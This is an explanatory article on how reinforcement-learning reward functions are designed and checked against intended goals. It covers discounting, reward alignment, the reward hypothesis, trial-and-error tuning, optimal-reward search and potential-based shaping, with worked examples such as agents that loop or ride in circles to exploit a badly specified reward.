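# How reward functions are designed and checked against intended goals in reinforcement learning

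## What a reward function says, and what it means for it to match a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a numerical signal, the reward. The system tries actions and shifts towards the behaviour that brought higher rewards, without being told which actions to take. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list Go, chess, poker, the cooling of data centres and the fine-tuning of language models among the method's successes. In each case, somebody had to supply the formula that produces the rewards. That formula is called the reward function, and choosing it is called reward design.

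The choice of formula matters because the system learns to maximise whatever the formula measures. If that differs from what the designer intended, a better learning algorithm only makes the system better at maximising the wrong thing.

### The basic vocabulary

The learning system is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the agent's cell in a grid or the position of the pieces on a chess board. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the reward function assigns a number to that step. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

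The agent's aim is a high total over the whole trajectory, which researchers call the return. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give the standard definition, which written out is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point on each of its first two steps and gains 10 on the third, when it arrives. With γ = 0.9 the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. With γ = 0.5 it is −1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 1. Chance usually affects what happens, so one policy can lead to many trajectories. The agent tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over those trajectories, weighted by their probabilities.

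A chess program that receives 1 for a win and 0 at every other moment has a sparse reward, meaning one that rarely comes. Sparse rewards are easy to interpret. In this example, the expected return without discounting is the probability of winning. But they are hard to learn from, because an untrained program playing at random rarely wins, and when it does, the reward doesn't show which of forty moves earned it. A dense reward comes at most steps, such as a few points for every metre a car advances. Muslimani and colleagues note that practitioners use dense rewards more often because they are easier to learn from, although they bring more ways to get the formula wrong. Part of that risk comes from reward shaping, which means adding reward for steps that look helpful.

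### The goal, the task metric and the reward

People often use "objective" for three different things: the designer's goal, the measure used to evaluate the finished agent, and the signal used to train it. For a self-driving car, the goal is whatever the people concerned want from the car, and much of it may never be written down. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) count passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those people, and note that the weight each group deserves may vary by region.

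The task metric is the measure the designer uses to judge a trained policy, such as the share of test drives that reach their destination without a collision. The reward is what the agent receives in training, such as points for progress and a penalty for a crash. A policy may collect a great deal of reward and still do badly on the metric. It may also do well on the metric but serve the goal badly, since a drive that forces a cyclist off the road counts as a success if it reaches its destination without a collision. Knox and colleagues recommend making the return equivalent to the main metric where possible, which solves the first problem but not the second.

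Differences in vocabulary between fields add to the confusion. Control engineers minimise a cost, while reinforcement learning researchers maximise a return. Researchers in evolutionary algorithms speak of fitness, and economists of utility.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses an example to separate the goal from the reward. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent, maximises whatever reward she writes for him. The goal is the task Alice has in mind, and the reward function is only her way of conveying it to Bob.

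### A reward function ranks trajectories and gambles

Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Its meaning comes from the preferences that the rewards express once the agent adds them up.

A reward function and a discount factor together give every trajectory a return, and these returns rank the trajectories. Changing the discount factor alone can change the ranking. A reward of 4 two steps from now is worth 3.24 at γ = 0.9, which is more than a reward of 3 now, but it is worth only 1 at γ = 0.5. Two designers who use the same reward function with different discount factors may therefore have set their agents different problems.

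Expected return extends the order over trajectories to probability distributions over them. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a car that can complete its drive (return 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A policy that completes the drive 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. It therefore ranks below certain success but above staying parked, and a certain crash ranks last.

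Many reward functions rank trajectories in the same order. Multiplying every reward by 2 doesn't change the order, but adding a constant can, because it changes each trajectory's return by an amount that depends on its length. In an example from Knox, an agent in a grid receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal cell, with no discounting. Its return is minus the number of steps, so the shortest route ranks first. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so wandering forever ranks first instead. Adding a constant preserves the order when all trajectories from a given state have the same length.

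A reward function can also seem to describe the goal but rank trajectories differently from the goal. In the same grid, suppose the agent receives 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. The direct route from three cells away earns a total of 3, but stepping back and forth forever earns unlimited reward.

### What reward alignment means

Reward alignment is the degree to which the ranking from a reward function and its discount factor agrees with the ranking of the people concerned. Muslimani and colleagues measure it with their trajectory alignment coefficient. Definitions of full agreement differ slightly. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, call a reward function human-aligned if it adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories. Knox's definition of perfect alignment also requires the order to match over gambles.

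A reward function can meet the looser definition and still fail the stricter one. In the car example, the reward correctly ranks success above parking and parking above a crash. But it also ranks a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of crashing above staying parked, which Knox marks as a mismatch with the human ordering. Changing the crash return from −50 to −1,000 keeps the three trajectories in the same order but lowers the gamble's expected return to −91, well below that of parking. Any crash return below −90 would also rank the gamble below parking. Only the order of the returns matters when outcomes are certain, but when they are uncertain, the sizes of the returns determine how much risk the agent should take.

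The definition assumes that people have such a ranking. Their ranking may be incomplete, and a passenger in a hurry may have a different one from a pedestrian at a crossing. Where people disagree, a reward function can match one person's ranking or an agreed compromise, and anyone who claims it is aligned has to say which.

A weaker test is whether people would approve of what an agent did if it maximised the reward perfectly. A reward function that ranks all policies correctly passes this test, but so do many that get the ranking wrong below the best policy. Abel and colleagues illustrate what the test leaves out with a well-known four-by-three grid containing a goal cell and a fire cell. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" determines the best behaviour, but not whether walking into the fire is worse than standing at the start for ever.

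For example, suppose two reward functions both give 1 for reaching the goal, and one also gives −1 for entering the fire, which ends the run. If every move works as intended and γ is below 1, both have the same best policies, which take the quickest routes to the goal. But the reward function without the penalty gives 0 both to an agent that enters the fire and to one that never moves.

Errors in the lower part of the ranking would never show in an agent that already behaves perfectly, but they affect training. An agent in training behaves imperfectly most of the time, and the lower part of the ranking determines which mistakes it stops making first. Muslimani and colleagues therefore consider the weaker test too narrow for agents that learn while in use, whose performance over their whole lifetime matters. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification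 Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, add that training sometimes cannot reach the best policy. In that case, a reward that ranks the reachable policies correctly is more useful than one that only gets the best policy right.

The weaker test is enough for a small problem that an algorithm can solve exactly in simulation without causing harm along the way, because only the final policy matters. It also requires far less of people, who have to recognise good behaviour but need not compare every kind of failure.

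### The reward hypothesis and its limits

All this presumes that some reward function can match the goal. That would follow from the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total, over time, of a single number that the agent receives. Richard Sutton formulated the hypothesis in 2004, and it appears in the standard textbook he wrote with Andrew Barto.

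Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
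- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: somebody who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between apple and chocolate to the same flip between banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Continuity is a stronger assumption than it seems. For example, it rules out the preferences of a person who would not accept any chance of a fatal crash, however small, in exchange for arriving on time.

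These four conditions already guarantee some reward, but one that may depend on everything that has happened so far. Standard algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two possible futures, let t be a step that comes before either, and let u measure how good a history is. The condition is then

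u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on t alone. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two futures or wipe it out. It may not reverse the difference or create one. The theorem states that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward and discount factor represent them, and a formal version exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The discount factor in the theorem may vary from step to step. A designer who fixes one value of γ for the whole task, as is usual, can express less.

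Some ordinary goals fail the conditions. For example, a taxi might need to earn as much as possible while keeping its average energy use within a limit. A fast trip earns 10 but exceeds the limit by 1 unit, while a slow trip earns 5 and exactly meets it. The slow trip is better because the fast one breaks the rule. But suppose each trip is mixed half and half with an idle shift that earns nothing and uses 1 unit less than the limit. The fast mixture now meets the limit and earns 5 on average, against 2.5 for the slow one, so the preference flips and independence fails. Bowling and colleagues use a small constructed environment to show the same for constrained goals in general. They also show that a strong dislike of variable returns can violate the fifth condition, since the best next action then depends on how lucky the agent has been so far.

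Abel and colleagues had earlier described a task in which an agent in a grid should always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. If the state records only the agent's position, no reward on states and actions can place those four policies above all others. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a short argument for the case where all four are meant to tie for best. It shows that any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is itself optimal. If left and up are both optimal in every cell, an agent that goes left in one cell and up in the next earns just as much reward as one that keeps to a single direction.

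The fifth condition leads to the same conclusion. Before the first move, "left, left" and "up, up" are equally good futures. After a first move to the left, "left, left" is better, and no scaling factor can turn a difference of zero into a positive one.

Such tasks are not unusual. For each setting they tested, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found sets that no reward could express. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

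Adding memory to the state often solves this problem. If the state also records the agent's last direction, a penalty of 1 for every turn captures the task exactly. Another option is to state the goal as something other than a sum of rewards, such as a temporal logic formula. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for stating goals, including Markov rewards, and found none that could express everything the others can and was also straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

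For goals that meet the five conditions, Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for building the reward function and discount factor from the preferences. The designer has the difficult task of ranking the possible steps and short sequences of steps, then finding, for each one, the odds at which a gamble between the best and the worst would be exactly as good. Designers who cannot do this get little help from the proof that a suitable reward function exists.

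## How reward functions are written in practice, and why performance guides the work

Few designers attempt such a ranking. Most write a formula by hand, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, and revise the formula until they are satisfied with the behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) mentions a joking name for this routine, "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections.

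### From features to a formula

The designer starts with a list of features, or things that matter to the task and that a sensor or simulator can measure. For a car, they might include progress, collisions, fuel use and passenger comfort. Turning each feature into a number takes judgement. Knox and colleagues first considered measuring progress as the share of the route completed. But that gives the same average score to a car that always stops halfway and to a car that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. The researchers would much prefer the second car for their own commutes.

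The designer then combines the features, usually in a weighted sum:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is the value of a feature at the current step. Each w is a weight, positive for features the designer wants to encourage and negative for those to discourage.

A published example comes from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the driving simulator CARLA in 2017 and trained a car in it. In the version that Knox and colleagues reproduce, the reward is

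r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

where Δ means the change since the previous step.

| Term | What it measures | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Δd | Distance gained along the shortest route to the goal | +1 per metre |
| Δv | Change in speed | +0.05 per km/h gained |
| Δc | Change in collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.00002 for the maximum damage |
| Δs | Change in the share of the car that is on the pavement | −2 for moving fully onto it |
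| Δo | Change in the share of the car that is in the other lane | −2 for moving fully into it |

Suppose that in one step the car advances 1 metre, speeds up by 2 km/h and moves a quarter of its body onto the pavement. It earns 1 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. If it later returns to the road, it gets the 0.5 back, slightly discounted, because the formula uses the change in how much of the car is on the pavement, not how long it stays there.

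The weights determine how much each feature counts relative to the others. Moving fully onto the pavement reduces the reward as much as losing 2 metres of progress. The maximum collision damage reduces it as much as losing 0.02 millimetres, although a collision also ends the run, so the car misses any reward it could still have received. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers set weights by trial and error partly because they have no principled way to compare features with different units.

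The exact weights matter more in some tasks than in others. The standard reward for Lunar Lander, a widely used test in which an agent lands a simulated spacecraft, has weights on vastly different scales. Giving every feature the same weight is ineffective, according to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026). In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote reward functions for a racing game. Nearly all of them, including those that had produced poor drivers, could be made to correlate almost perfectly with a successful reward function by changing only the weights. However, changing the weights was not always enough.

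*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) found much more room for error in simulations of a person's arm. In a task that tested how the simulated user reacted to a choice, any success bonus between 0.5 and 100 led to perfect accuracy, though larger bonuses slowed training. The weight on distance from the target could vary a thousandfold with hardly any effect. Both results came from agents trained without an effort penalty. When there was one, the designer had to balance it against the distance term, probably because the bonus and the distance term both favour reaching the target, whereas an effort penalty favours keeping still. Weights matter most when features conflict, as speed and safety do in driving.

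### How common trial and error is

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

Knox and colleagues had found the same practice in research on self-driving cars. They collected 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They chose ten for close study and wrote to the authors, because only one of the ten papers fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. The eight author teams that explained how they had arrived at their reward had all started with a weighted sum, then changed the weights or the features by hand until the algorithm learned a policy that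 satisfied them.

Both samples are small, and the results are not fully independent because three researchers worked on both papers. The driving survey covers only published research. But other teams have since described the same practice, though without counting cases. *Demystifying Reward Design* calls unstructured trial and error the prevailing approach. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, write that hand-designed rewards in robotics and games take a lot of work to construct, are difficult to tune and are often misaligned with what the designer intended. Many recent systems have a language model write and revise the reward, but they keep the same trial-and-error loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that later rounds in these systems mainly adjust weights.

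### Why designers select for performance

A reward that matches the task metric exactly is often sparse, like the chess program's reward for winning, which makes it hard to learn from. If a robot has to pick the right one of four actions ten times in a row, it succeeds about once in a million runs by acting at random, and a run with nine right choices earns 0 like any other failure. The designer therefore adds rewards for partial success, and the obvious way to check whether they help is to train an agent and see how well it does.

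As a result, the same formula has to specify the goal and help the agent learn to reach it. Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to reward "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Booth and colleagues point out that the textbook departs from this advice. For the Dyna-Q+ agent, Sutton and Barto replace the reward r with r + κ√τ, where τ is the time since the agent last tried the action and κ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus makes the agent explore, which helps it learn but is not part of the goal.

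When an agent trained on such a formula does badly, the designer can't easily tell whether the formula defines the wrong goal or defines the right goal but makes it hard to learn. An edit that raises the agent's score may have made learning easier, changed the goal, or done both.

Habit also plays a part. In an experiment that Booth and colleagues ran alongside their survey, 97% of the experts added shaping rewards, even though every algorithm available to them could learn from the sparse reward.

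Researchers also have little reason to look beyond scores. Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most of them report results on established benchmarks that come with a reward function. Many have therefore never had to write one, though the choice of reward can decide whether a practical project succeeds. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* identifies training performance as the primary measure of success in reward design and warns that it may not reflect alignment.

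For a long time, designers also had no good alternative. In their driving study, Knox and colleagues reported finding no research on how to measure how well a reward function matches the interests of the people it affects. In their experience, designers judged trained policies by eye and then considered how the reward might have caused any bad behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues published such a measure, the trajectory alignment coefficient, several years later.

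Selecting for performance catches some mistakes. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, such as a car that circles forever to collect points for progress. They suggest that the designers would have noticed such behaviour during tuning and changed the reward to prevent it. But designers can only fix problems that appear in the agents they train.

### The reward design problem

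Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized selection for performance in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. Researchers call this the reward design problem or the optimal reward problem. The formulation was modeled on evolution. An animal enjoys food and seeks it out, but its evolutionary fitness depends on its reproductive success, which the animal need not pursue or even know about.

The problem has four ingredients: a learning agent A, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments and a fitness function F, which is the task metric. For each candidate r, the designer places the agent in an environment drawn at random and lets it learn from r for its whole lifetime. This produces a history h, and F gives the history a score. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average score:

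r* = argmax E[F(h)]

where "argmax" means the choice of r that makes the average largest. Nothing in the definition requires r* to resemble F. The score covers the agent's whole lifetime, including its early mistakes, so a reward that speeds up learning has an advantage. Booth and colleagues use a similar definition but let the average cover several learning contexts, where a learning context is the algorithm, its settings and the environment.

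Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating satisfies its hunger for one step, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. After drinking, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking helps only by allowing the agent to eat.

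A reward function for this world assigns one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers tried 3,240 of them over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent thus loses less when it is not thirsty, which encourages it to drink on the way to food. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone included such a penalty for thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, the gap between the two numbers in the top row, and only a narrow range around it helped. Some agents received so much reward for not being thirsty that they drank too much and ate too seldom.

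The reward function that copied the metric most simply, with a positive reward for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this was because it had no negative rewards, which help exploration. The agent begins with estimates close to 0 for every action. If being hungry brings a small negative reward, actions the agent has already tried soon look worse than untried ones, so it tries something new.

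In a second world, the agent finds food by opening boxes, but the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent does in that period can score. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards still favoured opening boxes from the start, so the agent already knew how to open them when the food appeared. An agent with the best reward based on hunger alone had to start learning then.

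### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

These results support the best defence of selecting rewards by performance, which *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) develops in detail. It separates the reward function that expresses the designer's values from the one the agent learns from. If the designer's own reward is among the candidates, the best candidate will by definition serve the designer's values at least as well as the designer's own reward does. A different reward can do better when the agent is limited, for example by a short lifetime or too little computing power to plan far ahead.

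One of Sorg's examples takes place on a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating worms is easy, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm to it without eating the worm on the way. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Sorg searched for the best reward for agent lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function strongly rewarded eating worms and heavily penalised eating fish, the reverse of the designer's values. An agent with so short a lifetime could learn to fish but would not have enough time left to benefit. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward function favoured fish and heavily penalised worms, so the agent didn't settle for the easier food.

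Sorg compared these rewards with the designer's own values plus whichever constant worked best. Adding a constant is harmless here because all lifetimes in a comparison have the same length. The separately chosen rewards did better at every lifetime length, though only slightly at the shorter ones. With the designer's values, the agent switched to fishing only once lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

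Another experiment varied how far ahead the agent could plan. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each worm it ate, and a worm could be up to eight steps away. An agent that planned fewer steps ahead often saw no reward in any direction, so it moved at random. Sorg added a reward for actions the agent had not taken recently, which made it search more systematically and find more worms. Once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, the designer's reward led to the best behaviour, so the extra reward brought no benefit.

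This holds in general, because nobody can improve on an agent that already maximises the designer's reward perfectly. The defence therefore weakens as algorithms improve. A designer who needs a different reward today may do better by stating the goal directly once a stronger algorithm is available.

### What the defence assumes about the task metric

The argument rests on the assumption that the designer already has the right task metric. Sorg states this assumption explicitly and leaves finding out what the designer wants to other research. The assumption holds in the grid worlds because the researchers decided that only food counts.

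It is much less safe for a car. In another of Sorg's examples, a designer rewards a car for arriving and punishes it for crashing, then discovers that it drives on the shoulder because nothing in its goals forbids it. A search for the optimal reward would not correct the mistake if the metric also counted only arrivals and crashes. If driving on the shoulder helped the car arrive, the search would favour rewards that encouraged it.

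Even with the right metric, the reward that scores highest in a search is best only for the conditions used in that search. The reward that Sorg found for a lifetime of 25,000 steps steers the agent away from fish. If the agent lives longer, it keeps eating worms, and an agent with the reward chosen for 26,000 steps overtakes it. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to tune the reward, without considering the effect of this change.

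A reward that punishes fishing is also badly misaligned, since it ranks a life of eating worms above one of eating fish. This does no harm as long as the designer separately records what each is worth and judges the agent by that record. But if the reward is the only written statement of the goal, a stronger algorithm will become better at avoiding fish.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. In the first, watching an agent changes the designer's understanding of what the task requires, and the designer edits the reward only to match that new understanding. In the second, the designer tunes a shaping reward and keeps it separate from the true reward. Sorg's argument supports this second case. Eight of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, but none explicitly separated it from the true reward.

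## Rewarding helpful steps without changing the goal

A designer can keep the shaping reward, F, separate from the true reward, R, by training the agent on R + F and judging it by R alone. This works only if behaviour that earns a lot of R + F also earns a lot of R. The best-known shaping reward that failed this test comes from a bicycle simulation.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

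Klassen's (2016) university slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a short track of four positions in a row followed by the goal. Each move between neighbouring positions, in either direction, loses 1 point, and moving from the last position into the goal earns 100. Without discounting, riding straight from the first position to the goal earns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97, and every detour lowers the total.

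Suppose the designer now adds 3 points for each forward move between positions. A forward move earns −1 + 3 = 2 points and a backward move still earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. The direct ride earns 106 points, but an agent that first goes back and forth ten times earns 116. Reaching the goal ends the ride, so the agent earns more the longer it goes back and forth first.

### Potential-based shaping

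The bonus fails because the agent gains something by moving forward and doesn't have to give it back when it returns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough estimate of how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

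F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a more promising state and loses by moving to a less promising one. For a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted shaping rewards are:

- Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the next. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first of these terms shrinks to nothing as the run continues. The shaped return G′ of an endless run is therefore

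G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

where G is the return from the true reward. Shaping lowers the return of every trajectory from s₀ by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Expected returns shift by that amount too, so the best policies stay the best and, as Klassen points out, nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

On the bicycle track, Klassen sets the potentials of the four positions to 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential to 9. A forward move still earns 2 points, but a backward move now loses 4 (1 for the move and 3 for the drop in potential). Going forward and back again loses 2 points, as it did before shaping. The direct ride earns 106 points, and ten such detours reduce this to 86.

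A loop can earn shaping reward, although people sometimes summarise the result by saying it can't. Bahrpeyma (2026) corrects this summary in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.9, an agent that leaves a state of potential −3 and returns two steps later collects 0.81 × (−3) + 3 = 0.57. The loop gives the agent no advantage, because every endless trajectory from that state collects the same shaping total of 3.

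Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### When the guarantee holds

Trajectories being compared need the same starting conditions, because shaping subtracts the potential of the start state. A run that starts at potential 9 loses 9 points, while one that starts at potential 0 loses none, which can reverse their order. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, for endless runs, potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of gambles over trajectories if and only if the gambles share the same distribution of start states. Under that condition, shaping also leaves their alignment coefficient unchanged. An agent in training doesn't choose where it starts, so the condition matters mostly to people who compare recorded runs.

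Runs of finite length need more care. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the shaped return of a run that stops after T steps as

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's choices affect which state comes last and therefore the extra term. For example, a delivery robot might earn 10 for handing over a parcel and 0 for falling down the stairs beside the customer's door. Either event ends the run. The designer sets the potential to 0 at the start and at the delivery, but to 12 at the foot of the stairs because it is close to the door. Without discounting, the robot now earns 12 for falling and 10 for delivering.

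The usual remedy is to give every end state a potential of 0. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last state to subtract its potential. With an end potential of 0, falling makes the robot lose whatever potential it has built up. Without discounting, another value is also harmless if all runs end with the same one. On Klassen's track, which has no discounting, the goal's potential of 9 is harmless because a ride can end only there. With discounting, a shared nonzero value can change the ranking because the factor γᵀ shrinks it more the later a run ends.

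If potentials are zero at the end of an episode and the only true reward is for reaching a goal, every episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return, however close it came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end. This gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy, but has a stronger effect on learning speed.

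The shaping reward must also use the same discount factor as the return, as *Length Value Model* (2026) states. Suppose the agent discounts with γ = 0.9, but the designer leaves γ out of the formula and rewards the change in potential. Moving from potential 0 to 3 and back then earns 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, so the loop adds shaping reward each time. Many hand-written progress bonuses omit γ in this way, including the one for metres gained in the CARLA driving reward.

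### What the designer still has to supply

The theorem concerns which policies are best, not how fast an agent finds them. A bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering the agent away from useful parts of the environment, according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026). Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, lists invariance, interpretability and informativeness as the properties a designed reward should have. Potential-based shaping guarantees only invariance, meaning the best policies do not change.

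The ideal potential of a state is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from it. With this potential, no alternative looks better than a best action even when the agent considers only the next step, so the agent has little left to learn. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice designers estimate them.

Klassen describes two such estimates from the 1999 experiments. In the first, an agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The agent therefore makes roughly 0.8 cells of progress per step, so the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For example, a cell eight moves away has a potential of −10. In the second, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential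 depends on how many flags it already has. Ng and colleagues reported that potentials based on distances and subgoals could substantially reduce learning time.

Theory is less reliable when the agent is a neural network. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to every potential measurably improved learning, even though in theory this should not change what the agent ought to do.

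The guarantee also does not correct a faulty true reward. Sorg's car drove on the shoulder because its reward did not penalize doing so. With any amount of potential-based shaping, it would still drive there, and it might learn to do so sooner.

### Shaping in published driving research

Knox and colleagues surveyed research on self-driving cars more than twenty years after the theorem appeared and found hardly any sign of it. They judged that 13 of the 19 publications clearly used shaping and that two more arguably did. This took judgement because few papers discussed shaping and the "true" objective of driving isn't specified anywhere.

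Some of the 13 rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, overtaking other vehicles or steering straight. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Fuel cost can also conflict with safety, since a car may need to accelerate to avoid a collision. But people care about fuel cost in itself, so trading it against safety with the correct weights makes the drive better overall, whereas giving up safety to stay in the middle of the lane gains nothing that people want.

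Eight of the closely studied papers mixed shaping into the true reward. None of them offered a guarantee that this left the goal unchanged, and only two acknowledged using shaping. One of the two, by Jaritz and colleagues, reported that the car did not find the best line around the track, partly because its reward kept it in the middle.

Most of the eight papers also evaluated their trained cars by other measures and did not report the return. If one of these cars crashes often, a reader can't tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or the reward favoured driving that leads to crashes. Shaping can also speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, which Knox and colleagues consider a particular danger. A designer who looks only at early progress would mistake this for an improvement.

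Rewards written by language models have the same weakness. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its generated rewards are not guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged, partly because they omit the discount correction. A bonus available at every step may lead the agent to prolong the run. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids this but can still change how trajectories rank.

### Shaping that fades, and better starting points

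Designers can also make shaping temporary, so that the agent eventually learns from the true reward alone. Knox and colleagues discuss a car that crashes so often at first that a realistic collision penalty would teach it to stay parked. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, a method from 2022, phases out the shaping reward on a fixed schedule. It multiplies the shaping reward's contribution by a number that starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after every run until it reaches 0. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that enough training time has to remain afterwards for the agent to unlearn any bad habits.

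A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and build knowledge of the task into the agent's starting point, as Sutton and Barto recommend in their textbook. Many algorithms estimate the return that each action will bring, and the designer can set these estimates before training begins. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose estimates start at the potentials makes the same updates as one that starts without them and receives potential-based shaping. For many ways of choosing actions, the two agents also behave identically. The proof applies to agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the same for neural networks.

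### Recent methods that keep a guarantee

Many agents receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which helps them explore but can distract them from the task. Methods from 2024 keep such bonuses from changing the goal by subtracting each one later in the run. Forbes and colleagues tested these methods and the fading schedule on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are so rare that agents need a bonus to find any. None of the methods did better than the plain bonus.

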